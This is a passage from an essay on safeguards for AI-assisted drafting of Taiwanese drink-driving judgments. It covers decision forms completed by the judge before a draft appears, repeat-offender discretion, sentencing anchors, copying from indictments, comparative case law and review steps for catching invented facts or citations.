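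A lock then keeps the draft hidden until the judge completes the form. It must also hide previews, suggested phrases and proposed sentences, because any of these could influence an entry the judge hasn't made yet. A list of exhibits with links to the file can appear earlier, since it proposes no result. The lock applies only to the software's draft, so a judge who dislikes the form can still write the judgment by hand.

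Finally, the system keeps a dated record of every later change, with the old entry, the new one and a brief explanation. The judge must stay free to change anything, including the verdict, because reading a full text may expose a weakness that was not obvious on the form, and some judges regard writing as a test of the decision. The record shows whether a decision was made before or after the draft appeared. It also discourages judges from typing a full stop in every box to get the draft and filling in the form afterwards.

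### A separate field for repeat offending

Under Article 47 of Taiwan's Criminal Code, a person who finishes a prison sentence and within five years intentionally commits another offence punishable by imprisonment is a repeat offender, and the penalty for the new offence can rise by up to half. The increase used to be automatic. In 2019 the constitutional court held in Interpretation No. 775 that raising the minimum sentence regardless of the circumstances was unconstitutional, because the punishment might be out of proportion to the offence. According to the Shilin court, until the legislature amends the article, the court must decide in each case whether to increase the penalty.

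The judge in that case had to answer two questions. The first was whether the man was a repeat offender. He was, because he drove again on 2 September 2024, less than three years after finishing a six-month sentence for drink-driving on 29 September 2021. Software can check this reliably if it has the right dates.

The second question was whether to increase the penalty, which no calculation can settle. The judge reasoned that the defendant fitted the purpose of the rule because both offences were drink-driving and the earlier sentence had clearly failed to deter him. The judge imposed a six-month sentence, convertible into a fine at NT$1,000 a day.

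The indictment gave the dates and asked the court to treat the man as a repeat offender and increase the penalty, but it did not argue for the increase. A program given the entries "guilty", "confession" and "Article 185-3" would have had to take the reasons from elsewhere, most likely from old judgments. Taiwan's program was trained on rulings from 1996 to 2021. Most of those years came before Interpretation No. 775, when judges had to increase the penalty and did not need to justify it. The program could easily have drafted an increase with no reasons, or with standard reasons that no judge had considered.

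The final sentence of six months would not have revealed the problem. It is within the legal range with or without the increase and matches the man's previous sentence, so a reader can't tell from it whether the judge exercised the discretion or even noticed having it.

The form therefore needs one field that the software may calculate (repeat offender or not, with the dates) and another that only the judge may complete (increase or no increase, and why). It should also identify the conviction that justifies an increase. Later in the Shilin judgment, the judge counted the man's several earlier drink-driving convictions against him when setting the term. The judgment doesn't list these convictions, so it is unclear whether the sentence he finished in 2021 counted twice. If the judge had to enter each conviction either as a reason for the increase or as a factor in setting the term, he or she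 would at least have to consider whether any was being counted twice.

### The form filled in

Suppose that a man drinks beer at a friend's flat until 20:30 on 9 May 2026 and rides off on his scooter at 21:45. The police stop him at 21:50, and a breath test at 22:04 gives 0.41 milligrams per litre. He admits the offence and later writes to the court that he was only going two kilometres. In March 2023 he finished a four-month sentence for stealing a bicycle. The case is invented, and the completed form might look like this:

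| Field | The judge's entry | Place in the file |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and times | 0.41 mg/l; rode 21:45 to 21:50; tested 22:04 | Police report, p. 9; test printout, p. 11 |
| Element: drove a motor vehicle | Proved | Police report, p. 9; interview, p. 5 |
| Element: 0.25 mg/l or more | Proved | Printout, p. 11; calibration certificate, p. 12 |
| Element: intent | Proved; he knew he had been drinking and chose to ride | Interview, p. 6 |
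| Point raised: short journey | Not a defence, since the offence has no minimum distance | Letter, p. 20 |
| Decisive evidence, in the judge's words | An officer saw him riding, and the test 14 minutes later gave 0.41. His admission fits both. | Pp. 5, 9 and 11 |
| Outcome and law | Guilty; Article 185-3, paragraph 1, item 1 | |
| Repeat offender | Yes; four months for theft, completed 14 March 2023 | Record sheet, p. 15 |
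| Increase the penalty? | No; the theft had nothing to do with drinking or driving | |
| Sentence | Three months, convertible at NT$1,000 a day | |
| Made it heavier | Reading well above the limit; busy road at night | Pp. 9 and 11 |
| Made it lighter | Prompt admission; no accident; no earlier drink-driving | Pp. 5, 9 and 15 |
| Given little weight | Short journey | Letter, p. 20 |
| Form complete | 3 June 2026, 10:42 | |

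The software can check some of this before it releases the draft. He was tested nineteen minutes after setting off, which is soon enough for the test to be reliable. With that gap, the rough formula used earlier gives a level of about 0.43 when he left. The new offence came just over three years after he finished the earlier sentence, within the five-year period. Three months is within the legal range.

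The rider counts as a repeat offender, as the Shilin driver did, but this judge declines to increase his sentence. A program given only the dates would have treated the two men alike, which Interpretation No. 775 forbids.

The judge also uses the row for the defendant's letter to check whether the case must leave the program. If the defendant had written that he rested for an hour and thought the alcohol had worn off, he would have been denying intent. The judge could not simply have entered "not a defence", and the case would have left the program.

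Suppose the judge reads the draft the next morning, rereads the interview and sees that the man supports both his parents. The judge shortens the sentence to two months. The record would then show "4 June, 09:15: three months changed to two; supports both parents, interview p. 7". Two months is the ordinary minimum prison term in Taiwan, and the judge can impose it only after deciding against the increase, which raises the minimum as well as the maximum. Whenever the judge changes an entry, the software should check it against related entries, because correcting one part of a judgment can make another part wrong.

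### Whether the sentence must come first too

The main argument for having the judge decide the sentence before the draft appears comes from experiments on anchoring. The sentence is also where the judge's own decision affects the defendant most, because most of an admitted drink-driving case is routine. If the software proposes the sentence, the assurance that the judge decides first applies only to matters that were never seriously in doubt.

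The opposing argument is about consistency. A judge who sets a sentence alone relies on personal experience and perhaps the habits of one courthouse. 王 writes that different sentences in similar cases are common in Taiwan, and that courts can't explain all of them by saying that the defendants were different people. A defendant who faces an unusually harsh judge gains little from that judge deciding independently.

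Cai Xilei (2023), in *量刑信息系统建构的域外经验与中国方案*, reports that sentencing information systems have made sentences more consistent in countries including Canada, Australia, the Netherlands and Japan. In the systems Cai describes, judges search for the most similar past judgments, look at the circumstances and the spread of sentences, and then reach their own conclusion. This is good evidence for a searchable database, but weaker evidence for software that puts a single figure in the operative part.

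Taiwan's AI-based sentencing information system is separate from the drafting program, but the objections to it apply to any drafted sentence. Su Kaiping, a law professor at National Taiwan University, distinguishes between technology that serves as a better tool and technology that forces a court system to redefine its constitutional principles. In *人工智慧時代的司法韌性* (2026), Su puts AI-assisted sentencing in the second category and warns that the system may conflict with three constitutional guarantees:

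- due process and the right to litigate
- equality
- punishment in proportion to the offence

These doubts become more concrete if the figure is in a draft judgment. A defendant can't challenge the calculation behind a proposed sentence if nobody can explain it, and in a summary case he may never learn that the judge saw a proposed sentence. The model may also threaten equality by repeating past differences between groups of defendants, or by treating two people as alike because they share the few features it recognises. The constitutional court dealt with the proportionality problem in Interpretation No. 775. If a statute may not raise a minimum sentence without regard to the circumstances, it is hard to see why a program should be allowed to suggest a sentence without information about them.

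Su's doubts are serious, but they don't rule out every use of past sentences. Judges have long compared cases, and looking up what other courts imposed is not generally considered unconstitutional. The constitutional problem is greatest when the program turns old cases into a recommendation for this defendant. Writing about China, Wang Yijue (2025) similarly argues in *论人工智能时代量刑规范化的实体进路* that an accurately predicted sentence need not be just, and that technical assistance may turn into control. Ho, who compares systems in the United States, Malaysia and China, treats narrowing judges' discretion as a threat to their independence.

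If two judges see the same figure and each moves a fraction *w* of the way towards it, the gap between their sentences shrinks to (1 − *w*) times its original size. If *w* is 0.51, the average in the pathology experiment, judges who began at two and six months would end about two months apart instead of four. But if the figure doesn't reflect something important about the defendant, both judges move towards the same mistake, and their agreement makes the figure look more reliable than it is.

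The best compromise is probably for the judge to record a sentence and its grounds before seeing the range of sentences in similar cases. The judge then either keeps the sentence or changes it and gives a short reason. After that, the system unlocks the draft, which repeats the judge's final sentence. To save time, the court could show the range only when the judge's initial sentence falls outside what most judges impose.

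This arrangement wouldn't remove anchoring, because the range also gives the judge numbers to anchor on. But it would record how often the range changed a sentence, and by how much, which a court could not learn from a draft that already contained a penalty. Some judges would find it artificial to commit to a figure before looking anything up. A court could reasonably let them consult the database first, as long as the database shows a spread of past cases and no recommendation. Under either arrangement, the judge should decide on the sentence before seeing the draft.

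### What a judge would have to tell an assistant

Judges who hand their drafting to people face the same problem. According to Legis-pedia, the duties of judges' assistants include organising the parties' claims and evidence, proofreading judgments and handling other matters the judge assigns. The last item might include drafting, but the Judicial Reform Foundation doesn't read it that way and wants an explicit rule.

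In June 2026 the foundation proposed adding Article 26-1 to the regulation on selecting, training and managing judges' assistants. 李 (2026), in *盼改善司法過勞 司改會呼籲「法官助理草擬裁判書」制度化*, prints the draft in full. The judge would supply the gist of the ruling and the reasons for being convinced, and the assistant would record them and keep the editing history.

The foundation argues that judges can't delegate the task of becoming convinced by the evidence, but that a judge who has personally formed a view and set out the main reasons for it may tell an assistant to write a first draft. This argument applies almost as well to software. The foundation cites the American *Law Clerk Handbook*, which lists drafting orders and opinions among a clerk's general duties and leaves final responsibility with the judge.

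Without such a rule, drafts sometimes go out without the judge having looked at them, according to 林永頌, a director of the foundation, whose complaint is reported in 聯合新聞網's *法官助理草擬判決 應制度化並提供理由* (2026). The foundation is a campaigning group, and the report gives no figures. The foundation adds that the lack of rules also discourages conscientious judges from delegating, because colleagues may think them lazy. A clear form could help those judges by showing what they did themselves.

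The draft article is an incomplete model for software. The gist of a ruling presumably includes the sentence, but the article doesn't mention the grounds for it or an answer to each defence. The assistant writes the record, so it contains what the assistant understood, whereas the judge fills in the form. The article also doesn't require the time of the instruction to be recorded, although a dated editing history would probably make the order clear.

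Assistants work on one-year contracts, and the foundation's chairman, 黃旭田, worries that complaining about their workload could put their jobs at risk. For the same reason, an assistant may hesitate to tell a judge that the reasons are inadequate. Software with a lock doesn't have this problem and can reject every incomplete form, but it can't tell whether a completed form makes sense, as a good assistant can.

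### A judge's own rules for using AI

Scott Schlegel, a state appeal court judge in Louisiana, uses ordinary chatbots in his work. *AI in Chambers* (Schlegel, 2025) sets out his ten-phase framework, which he presents as one judge's evolving approach, not official policy. In the first phase, the judge reads the briefs and the record, does preliminary legal research and considers whether AI is suitable for the case, all without using AI.

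The AI then prepares a neutral memo on the facts, arguments and procedure, without conclusions. The judge tests it by asking for the strongest argument in favour of the lower court's ruling and the best reply, and keeps a note of its mistakes. Drafting starts only in the fifth phase, "once a position is set". In Schlegel's sample prompt, the judge tells the AI which way to rule and fills in a blank with the reasons. The later phases cover editing, an AI check of the draft and a human check of every citation and factual claim.

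This is close to the form, except that the judge reads the AI's memo before fixing a position. This matters because a memo can influence a decision without recommending anything, by giving one argument two paragraphs and another half a line. On appeal, the judge can compare the memo with briefs from both sides. In a summary drink-driving case, however, the main document is the indictment, so a "neutral" summary would mostly repeat the prosecutor's account. Schlegel's framework also depends on the judge's self-discipline, because nothing in it prevents somebody from asking for a draft first.

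Two of his prompts would improve the form. In one, the AI lists any points of appeal that the draft has missed and asks the judge how to deal with each. A court could adapt this so that the judge first lists the defendant's points from the file, and the software then adds any that the judge overlooked. The order also matters here, since a judge who began with the software's list might never look for the letter that it had missed. In the other, the judge asks for the best counterargument. The judge could do this after completing the form and before seeing the draft, which will otherwise agree with whatever the judge has entered. This would waste time in an admitted case with a clear reading, but it could be worthwhile where the judge had hesitated over the increase or the sentence.

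### Time and mechanical answers

The most practical objection is that a full form may take as long as writing the judgment. Wu and Chung report in *Courts to trial AI to draft rulings*, the first of the Taipei Times reports, that overtime caused by paperwork was one reason for digitising the courts' procedures, and another document would add to that paperwork. The facts of an admitted case may need only one sentence referring to the indictment, so the judge could spend longer on the elements than on the paragraph they replace.

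Much of the form records work that the judge has to do anyway, such as checking the printout or choosing the sentence, so only the recording is extra. A judge who has just read the file can probably enter the page numbers quickly, and the note on the evidence is two sentences long. But the objection about the savings is correct, because once the judge has supplied the findings, the reasons, the sentence and its grounds, very little remains for a language model to write. Ordinary document-assembly software, which inserts entries into fixed text, could turn the scooter form into a judgment without inventing anything. In the simplest cases, a court that designs the form well may no longer need AI for the drafting. A language model might then be more useful for comparing the form with the file.

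The law may reduce the savings further. 楊 reports that a draft amendment of April 2026 would relax what a conviction must contain and extend the use of shortened judgments. In August a legislator, 林淑芬, claimed that under the Judicial Yuan's version, judges would not have to write a judgment for sentences of up to two years. 聯合新聞網's *減書記官工作壓力 司法院拚明年1月設全國電話中心* reports that the Judicial Yuan's secretary-general rejected her account, which also alleged a bargain with the government. If anything like that became law, most drink-driving cases would have no judgment to draft. The form would then be more valuable than the software, because it might be the only written record of why the judge convicted.

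A harder objection is that a judge can fill in the form mechanically. After two hundred scooter cases, a judge can click "proved" three times and paste the note on the evidence from the last form. The lock may make this worse, since the quickest way to reach the draft is to complete the boxes with as little thought as possible.

Some features make careless entries harder. A judge who copies the reading from the indictment risks a mismatch with the test record. The software can flag a note that is identical to the previous forty, or a page reference that leads to the wrong document. It can also log which documents the judge opened, although that doesn't show the judge read them. None of these checks is conclusive. Two ordinary cases may deserve the same note, and a judge who has to vary the wording to avoid a warning will learn to change a few words. Long forms probably encourage careless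 entries, which is a reason to leave out every field that doesn't affect the judgment.

The form makes a judge's carelessness easier to detect. Nobody can tell when a judge has only skimmed an indictment before signing a one-sentence reference to it. But if the judge writes the same note on fifty forms and never records a circumstance that made a sentence lighter, a colleague can see the pattern and ask about it. The form is least useful when a judge gives the whole job to somebody else. An assistant with the judge's password could read the file, choose the sentence and complete every field conscientiously, and the record would look like a careful judge's work.

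## Keeping the court's reasons from being copied out of the indictment or a template

When the judge has completed the form, the program has to turn the entries into a judgment. A judgment normally contains more text than the form, and the program can take the rest from the indictment, which is its main input, or from the standard wording of past judgments, which it learned during training.

The indictment is about the right defendant, but it gives the prosecutor's account, usually written before the defendant has had a chance to answer it. A draft that copies it will repeat any mistakes, such as a wrong date. Wording taken from past judgments sounds neutral but was written about other people. A language model learns to predict the words of the judgments it trains on, and it learns the most common phrases best. It may therefore write that a defendant showed remorse because judgments usually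 mention remorse at that point, even if nobody considered the question in this case.

Template-driven reasoning means giving reasons in standard wording that would read the same whatever the evidence showed. One way to detect it is to move the passage into another defendant's judgment. If it fits equally well there, it doesn't explain either result. Standard wording is fine for stating the burden of proof, which should read the same in every judgment, but not for explaining why the evidence in a particular case convinced the court.

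### Two drivers and one paragraph

Judges borrowed from indictments and templates before they had AI. One Shilin District Court judge sentenced two drink-drivers within about two months, in cases 113-審交簡-433 (December 2024) and 114-審交簡-37 (February 2025). In both judgments, he used one sentence to adopt the prosecutor's facts, evidence and articles of law, and attached the prosecutor's document.

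| | Case 433 | Case 37 |
|---|---|---|
| Breath reading | 0.25 mg/l | 0.32 mg/l |
| Evidence the judge added | Confession in court; calibration certificate | Confession in court |
| Previous conduct | "Acceptable" | "Good" |
| Seriousness | "Slight" | "Not serious" |
| Work and monthly income | Property; about NT$60,000 | Plumbing and electrical work; just over NT$50,000 |
| Dependants | Parents in their sixties | Two children and a mother in her seventies |
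| Sentence | Two months, convertible into a fine | Two months, convertible into a fine |

The two sentencing paragraphs are about 90% identical, measured by character. Both begin with the danger to other road users and the government's repeated campaigns, followed by the point that car accidents usually do more harm than motorcycle accidents. Even this standard wording depends slightly on the facts, because both men were driving cars.

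The identical sentences are not suspicious, because two months is the ordinary minimum prison term and both men were first-time drink-drivers who had caused no accident. But it is impossible to tell whether the judge gave any weight to the children, the parents or the incomes, because each man would probably have received two months anyway.

Adopting the prosecutor's text caused a different problem in case 37, where the judgment incorporates the prosecutor's attack on a denial that the driver had abandoned by confessing in court. The driver had stopped drinking at midnight and set off at 07:30. During the investigation he admitted that he had drunk alcohol and later driven, but he denied the offence because he had felt clear-headed. The prosecutor dismissed this as an evasion and listed the test record, the calibration certificate and other documents. Those documents prove his alcohol level,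 but not what he believed about it when he set off. His confession may well have settled that point.

In case 433, the adopted facts leave a gap in the timing. The prosecutor wrote that the man drank at about 20:00 and drove the next afternoon, when the police stopped him at 16:08. If he had stopped drinking at 20:00, he would have needed a level of about 1.46 then to have 0.25 left, assuming the same hourly fall of 0.06 as earlier. That is dangerously high, so he probably drank later into the night or again the next day. The court could convict him without resolving this, because he admitted the offence and 0.25 is exactly the legal limit. But a judge who had to write out the facts might have noticed the gap and asked him about it.

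A program could have produced either judgment almost word for word from the entries "guilty", "confession" and "cite the indictment". That is a reasonable argument for automating such judgments. It also means a developer can't prove that a program writes adequate reasons just by showing that its drafts resemble what judges write.

### When the judge corrects the prosecutor

Judges can also adopt most of an indictment and correct the rest. In Chiayi District Court case 112-訴-407, decided in March 2025, the prosecutor had charged the driver of an unlicensed taxi as a joint offender in a card fraud. His passenger was using victims' credit-card details to buy electronics and prepaid points. The judge made these changes to the alleged facts:

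- removed the driver's name from the opening line
- deleted a reference to money laundering, which the trial prosecutor had already withdrawn
- added the unlawful use of personal data
- added that the driver could foresee the fraud and still chose to assist it
- corrected the year from 2021 to 2022

The change of role needed a long explanation. The evidence didn't show that the driver had shared the plan from the start or carried out any element of the offence himself. But the passenger hadn't tried to hide what he was doing. He had the driver take him from Changhua to chain stores in Chiayi and Kaohsiung, although the same chains have branches all over Taiwan, and he left the goods in a small truck in a remote part of Tainan. The judge concluded that the driver must have foreseen that something illegal was going on and had accepted it to earn his fare. The driver got six months, whereas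 the ordinary minimum for a joint offender is a year.

The judge made a much smaller correction in Taichung District Court case 114-中簡-2313, from April 2026. The defendant had bought a prepaid phone card and given it to a stranger the same day. Fraudsters used the number to arrange a meeting outside a convenience store, where the victim handed over NT$650,000. The judge corrected the store's street number and adopted the rest of the prosecutor's facts and evidence.

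The judge also refused to increase the penalty for repeat offending. The prosecutor had argued that both of the defendant's offences were intentional and showed a weak response to punishment. The judge answered that the earlier offence, endangering the public, differed from the current one in its nature, circumstances and the interests it harmed.

A program working only from the prosecutor's document would probably have handled these points as follows:

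| Prosecutor's text | Court's correction | Likely draft | What could catch the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offence in 2021 | 2022 | Repeats 2021 | Comparison with dated documents in the file |
| Driver was a joint offender | He only assisted | Convicts him as a joint offender, or contradicts itself | A separate entry for each defendant's role |
| Wrong street number | Correct number | Repeats the wrong number | Comparison with the victim's statement |
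| Increase for repeat offending | No increase | Adopts the prosecutor's argument | A field that only the judge can complete |

The driver's role is the hardest of these to correct. If the judge enters Article 30, which covers assisting, but also tells the program to cite the indictment for the facts, the draft would describe the driver as a joint offender in the facts but as an accessory in the legal reasoning. Contradictory reasons make a judgment unlawful, so the judge would have been better off with no draft. Taiwan's 2023 program seems to have let judges choose only whether to cite the indictment's facts, with no way to accept most of them and change a few phrases.

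The wrong street number probably didn't affect the result, since the date, the shop and the sum still identified the event. But the correction is good evidence that somebody compared the prosecutor's account with the file. Published judgments contain only the corrections that courts made, so these two cases don't show how often judges miss errors.

### Courts on judgments copied from one party

Appeal courts have had to decide when a judgment copied from one side's submissions should stand. Three leading cases, from the United States, England and Canada, are all civil, and none involves AI.

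In the US Supreme Court's *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985), a woman claimed a city had refused to hire her as a manager because of her sex. According to Quimbee's case summary, *Anderson v. Bessemer City*, the trial court issued a short memorandum with its findings and its conclusion in her favour, then asked the parties for proposed findings. The court therefore decided the case before the lawyers did the drafting. An appeal court may overturn a finding of discriminatory intent only if it is clearly erroneous. According to a 1997 federal appeal ruling reproduced by Alexi, a legal research company, *Anderson* also means that an appeal court may not reverse a judgment solely because the judge adopted a party's findings word for word.

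*Memorandum from Hall to Liebman* describes how American judges would commonly announce the result, ask the winner's lawyers to write the findings, and perhaps adopt them without giving the loser a formal chance to object. American courts were uncomfortable with this practice, and in 1964 the Supreme Court strongly criticised a trial judge for adopting findings mechanically.

The English case, *Crinion v. IG Markets* (2013), concerned a father and son who owed money on financial trading accounts. The legal academic Charles Mitchell told Brown (2013) by email that 94 per cent of the judgment was copied from the claimant's closing submissions. Kingsley Napley's *Court of Appeal criticises first-instance judgment for “plagiarism” of Counsel’s closing submissions* (2013) reports that the Court of Appeal strongly criticised this. But The Irish Times' *Dublin father and son lose London appeal over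 share dealing losses* reports that the father and son lost their appeal, and that they had challenged the copying and not the underlying claims.

According to New Law Journal's *IG Markets Ltd v Crinion and another* (2013), a judge may use one side's submissions extensively, with acknowledgement, even for the reasoning that decides the case. The judge must then make it clear that he or she fully considered the other side's arguments and exercised independent judgment. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Electronic plagiarism?* (2013), copying is wrong when it makes the judge appear not to have really engaged with the losing side's case.

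The Supreme Court of Canada's *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital and Health Center et al* (2013) concerned a child who suffered brain damage at birth. The trial judge found three doctors, a nurse and the hospital liable for about four million dollars. He had copied 321 of his judgment's 368 paragraphs from the plaintiffs' submissions without acknowledgement. York University's *Supreme Court of Canada condones copying in Cojocaru* (2013) explains that two judges of the provincial appeal court ordered a new trial because they thought the copying displaced the presumption that a judge has acted with integrity and impartially. The third judge found the copying troubling but insufficient.

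The Supreme Court agreed with the third judge. Copying invalidates a judgment only if a reasonable person who knew the circumstances would conclude that the judge had not considered the evidence and decided the issues independently. The trial judge had rejected some of the plaintiffs' submissions, changed the damages and stated his final conclusions in his own words. Slaw's *Judicial Copying in Reasons for Judgment Isn’t Wrong of Itself* (2013) supports the result and argues that the legal system couldn't work efficiently without copying.

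But the Supreme Court then examined the reasons and dismissed the claims against four of the five defendants. On several points, the trial judge had found negligence without evidence that it caused the injury. The copying may not have caused these mistakes, since judges also make mistakes when they write in their own words, but the case shows that a judgment can pass the test for copying and still be wrong about most of the defendants.

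These rules need adjusting for a prosecutor's text in a criminal case. A closing submission comes after the evidence and normally deals with the other side's argument, whereas a prosecutor writes an indictment before the trial. In a Taiwanese summary case, the defendant may never submit anything for the judge to consider. The prosecutor also carries the burden of proof, so copying the prosecutor's reasons risks treating an allegation as its own proof. *Justice Shortchanged?* (Chong, 2022) argues that judges must have deliberated from a neutral perspective, whether or not they acknowledge the source. The Shilin judgments acknowledge their source by attaching the prosecutor's document, but this doesn't show how the judge assessed the driver's claim to have felt clear-headed.

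Taiwan's code, however, expressly allows courts to cite the prosecutor's text in minor cases if their own findings are the same. A foreign rule against copying can't make that unlawful. The English requirement to deal with contrary arguments is still a useful standard for drafting software, especially if the defendant has denied something or written to the court.

The Canadian test would be harder to apply to AI drafts. The court treated the trial judge's departures from the plaintiffs' text as evidence that he had thought about the case, but a language model can rephrase every sentence of an indictment without anybody thinking about the case. The result might share few exact phrases with the indictment, so a comparison like the one that produced the 94 per cent figure would miss the borrowing.

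### Whether writing tests the decision

Copying also removes the test of a decision that, as mentioned earlier, some judges find in writing: difficulty in explaining a verdict is a warning that it may be wrong. A formula shows how much the warning is worth:

odds that the decision is right, after writing = odds before × P(reasons come easily | right) / P(reasons come easily | wrong)

Suppose that 980 of a judge's 1,000 provisional decisions are right, and that the judge can easily write convincing reasons for 99 per cent of the right decisions and 60 per cent of the wrong ones. When the reasons come easily, the odds that the decision is right rise from 49 to 1 to about 81 to 1. The judge would struggle to write reasons for about 18 decisions, eight of them wrong, and could reconsider them. These numbers are invented, but the argument's structure doesn't depend on them.

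A program that writes fluent reasons for any verdict makes both probabilities equal to 1, so the odds stay at 49 to 1. None of the eight wrong decisions causes any difficulty. A judge who takes the program's fluency as support for the verdict may also become more confident without good reason.

Having judges write the reasons themselves probably changes the outcome of very few routine cases. If one provisional decision in 1,000 were wrong, and judges caught 40 per cent of those errors while writing, they would correct one decision in 2,500. A court might reasonably prefer that judges spend the time on contested cases. Judges can also write convincing reasons for bad decisions, particularly if they have written hundreds of similar judgments.

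Standard wording also weakens the argument. The Shilin judge wrote very little about the evidence in either case, so having a program draft the judgments instead would have done little to reduce the testing of guilt.

If the judge writes a short note on the decisive evidence before the program drafts anything, the note can reveal many of the problems that writing the full reasons would. In the case of the driver who felt clear-headed, a judge asked to explain in one sentence how the driver knew he was unfit to drive would have seen the difficulty immediately. But a short note tests only the point it covers, and a longer explanation might reveal a conflict elsewhere, such as the timing in the other Shilin case. The note is probably enough when the defendant admits the charge and the case has one simple issue. If the defendant disputes intent, the judge should write the full reasons.

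### Rules for the draft

The program should link every finding to a page in the file. The judge in the Taichung phone-card case did this by hand, giving page numbers for the criminal record, the defendant's personal circumstances and the statement that the defendant had received no money. A link to the indictment isn't enough, because an indictment isn't evidence of what it alleges. The program can check whether the page contains the figure or date in the draft, but the judge must decide whether the page proves the finding.

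The draft should also mark text taken from the indictment, and use a different mark for standard wording. The safest method is to have ordinary code insert the prosecutor's sentences unchanged and label them. If a language model rewrites the indictment and labels its own text, the labels may be wrong. The judge should be able to change one marked phrase without rejecting the whole passage, as the Chiayi judge did.

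Where the judge has given no reason for a conclusion, the program should leave a visible gap. It may insert the legal rule on confessions, but it should not write that a defence "cannot be believed" unless the judge has recorded that conclusion and a reason for it. The court should not be able to issue the judgment until the judge has filled the gap or deleted the sentence that needed it. Some judges will find this irritating, especially for minor details, so the program should leave gaps only where the judgment needs a reason.

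Developers should train and test the program on extra acquittals, because few past judgments are acquittals. This won't bias the program toward acquittal, since the judge chooses the verdict.

Adding more acquittals to the training data could still teach the model to invent reasons. The flaw that led to an acquittal is often missing from the indictment, so a model trained on pairs of indictments and acquittals learns to state flaws that aren't in its input. To avoid this, the developer could extract the court's main ground from each old judgment and add it to the input in the same form as a judge's note. The same method would help with convictions in which the court corrected the prosecutor.

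The developer can run a simple test by giving the program the same indictment twice, once with "guilty" and once with "not guilty", and leaving the grounds blank. A safe program would leave gaps in both drafts where the reasons belong. If it writes two convincing explanations, it is inventing reasons or borrowing them from other cases. The developer should report the results for acquittals separately, because good results on convictions could hide poor ones.

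### One paragraph before and after

The invented scooter case from the form shows the difference. Given the judge's entries but none of these rules, a program might write:

> The defendant drank beer at a friend's flat and then set off on his scooter, although he knew he could no longer ride safely. The police stopped him and measured 0.41 milligrams of alcohol per litre of breath. He has admitted the offence, and his admission agrees with the evidence. His claim that he was travelling only a short distance is an attempt to avoid responsibility and cannot be believed. Despite repeated government campaigns, he disregarded public safety. In view of his remorse, education and family circumstances, a sentence of three months is appropriate.

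With the rules, the draft might look like this. Italics mark text from the indictment, bold marks standard wording, and the rest comes from the judge's entries:

> *The defendant drank beer at a friend's flat until 20:30 on 9 May 2026* (interview, p. 5) *and rode off on his scooter at 21:45* (police report, p. 9). He knew he had been drinking and chose to ride (interview, p. 6). **A confession cannot be the only evidence for a conviction.** An officer saw him riding, and the test 14 minutes later gave 0.41. His admission fits both (pp. 5, 9 and 11). He wrote that he was going only two kilometres (letter, p. 20), but this is not a defence because the offence has no minimum distance. The sentence is three months. The reading was well above the limit, and he rode on a busy road at night (pp. 9 and 11). In his favour, he admitted the offence promptly, caused no accident and had no earlier drink-driving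 conviction (pp. 5, 9 and 15). GAP: There is no entry for education, work or family.

The first draft reads more smoothly but misstates the judge's decision. The judge found the distance legally irrelevant and never disbelieved the rider about it. The judge also found only that the rider knew he had been drinking, not that he knew he could no longer ride safely. Nobody had recorded any remorse.

The gap at the end of the second draft can also affect the sentence. In the earlier example, the judge shortened the sentence after reading on page 7 that the rider supported both his parents. The first draft mentions "family circumstances" as if the judge had already considered them, so the judge would have had less reason to look. A judge in a hurry could still type the same phrase into the gap, and the program could not detect whether anyone had opened page 7.

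## Reviewing the draft and testing whether the review works

Page links and visible gaps show a judge where to look, but they are useless if the judge signs without opening the file. A court that introduces drafting software therefore needs a set order for the review and a way to measure how many mistakes the review catches.

### Five steps before the judgment goes out

1. Compare the draft with the recorded decision. The verdict, the articles of law, the sentence and each finding should match the form.
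2. Check each fact against the file, and not only against the indictment.
3. Check that every article was in force on the relevant date, and that every cited case exists and supports the point.
4. Look for what the draft leaves out, starting from the file.
5. Read the whole judgment once from beginning to end, then sign it.

The review starts by comparing the draft with the form, because there is no point in checking the details of a judgment the judge didn't make. Software can do most of this comparison, and a mismatch should stop the review.

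In the second step, the judge has to compare the reading with the test printout. If the prosecutor mistyped it as 0.47, a draft copied from the indictment would repeat the error, so checking the draft against the indictment would not reveal it.

Each cited case needs three checks: whether it exists, whether it contains the quoted words, and whether the court decided it the way the draft claims. Gillers, an ethics professor quoted in a press report in the AI Incident Database, thinks a judge should read every case that a ruling cites, whether AI or a clerk found it. Allison Goddard, a federal magistrate judge in California, told the ABA Journal that she and her clerks use AI to look for invented cases before they issue an order. This extra check takes little effort, but it can't replace reading the cases, because the AI can also miss errors.

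To find omissions, the judge should go through the file's index and check whether the judgment deals with each document from the defendant, including any that arrived after the judge completed the form.

One-click adoption undermines all five steps. If a judge can immediately enter a draft as the ruling, as Taiwan's 2023 program reportedly allowed, one button covers reading, approving and issuing it, and the court can't tell afterwards which of these the judge did. Issuing the draft without careful review also becomes the fastest option. A safer program would disable the "issue" button until the judge has filled every gap and confirmed the facts that determine guilt and the sentence, each shown beside the page that proves it. It should ask for few confirmations, for the same reason that the form should be short.

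### Errors to expect

| Error | Example | Where the judge can find it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented fact or authority | A witness who appears nowhere in the file, or a case that doesn't exist | The file, or a legal database |
| Wrong number | A reading of 0.47 instead of 0.41, or a date from someone else's criminal record | The test printout, or the record sheet |
| Omitted defence | The letter about the mouthwash | The index of the file, and the form's row for points raised |
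| Outdated law | An automatic increase for repeat offending, as before Interpretation No. 775 | The current article and later constitutional rulings |
| Reasons that contradict the outcome | Facts that describe a joint offender, followed by a conviction for assisting | The facts and the legal reasons, read together |

Anyone with a legal database can discover that a cited case doesn't exist, but spotting a wrong breath reading requires the case file. Public reports are therefore mostly about invented authorities. CBS News' *Georgia appeals court warns against AI-generated fake legal citations* cites researcher Damien Charlotin's count of more than 1,600 incidents of AI hallucination (invented material) in courts and arbitration. Summary drink-driving judgments cite few cases, so nobody outside the court would notice most of their errors.

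### Two rulings withdrawn in the United States

The best-documented failures of review involve two federal judges who withdrew rulings in July 2025. Both judges were ruling in civil cases, which involved far more legal argument than a drink-driving judgment does.

Julien Neals, a judge in New Jersey, issued an opinion on 30 June in a case brought by investors against the drug company CorMedix. Defence lawyers wrote to him on 22 July about errors in it, and the next day he had it removed from the docket, the court's public record of the case. Grassley (2025), a letter from the senator who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, lists the errors. The opinion quoted the company as claiming to have "resolved all issues related to manufacturing", but the cited source didn't contain those words. The opinion also attributed quotations to court decisions that didn't contain them, and said courts had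 denied motions to dismiss that they had granted.

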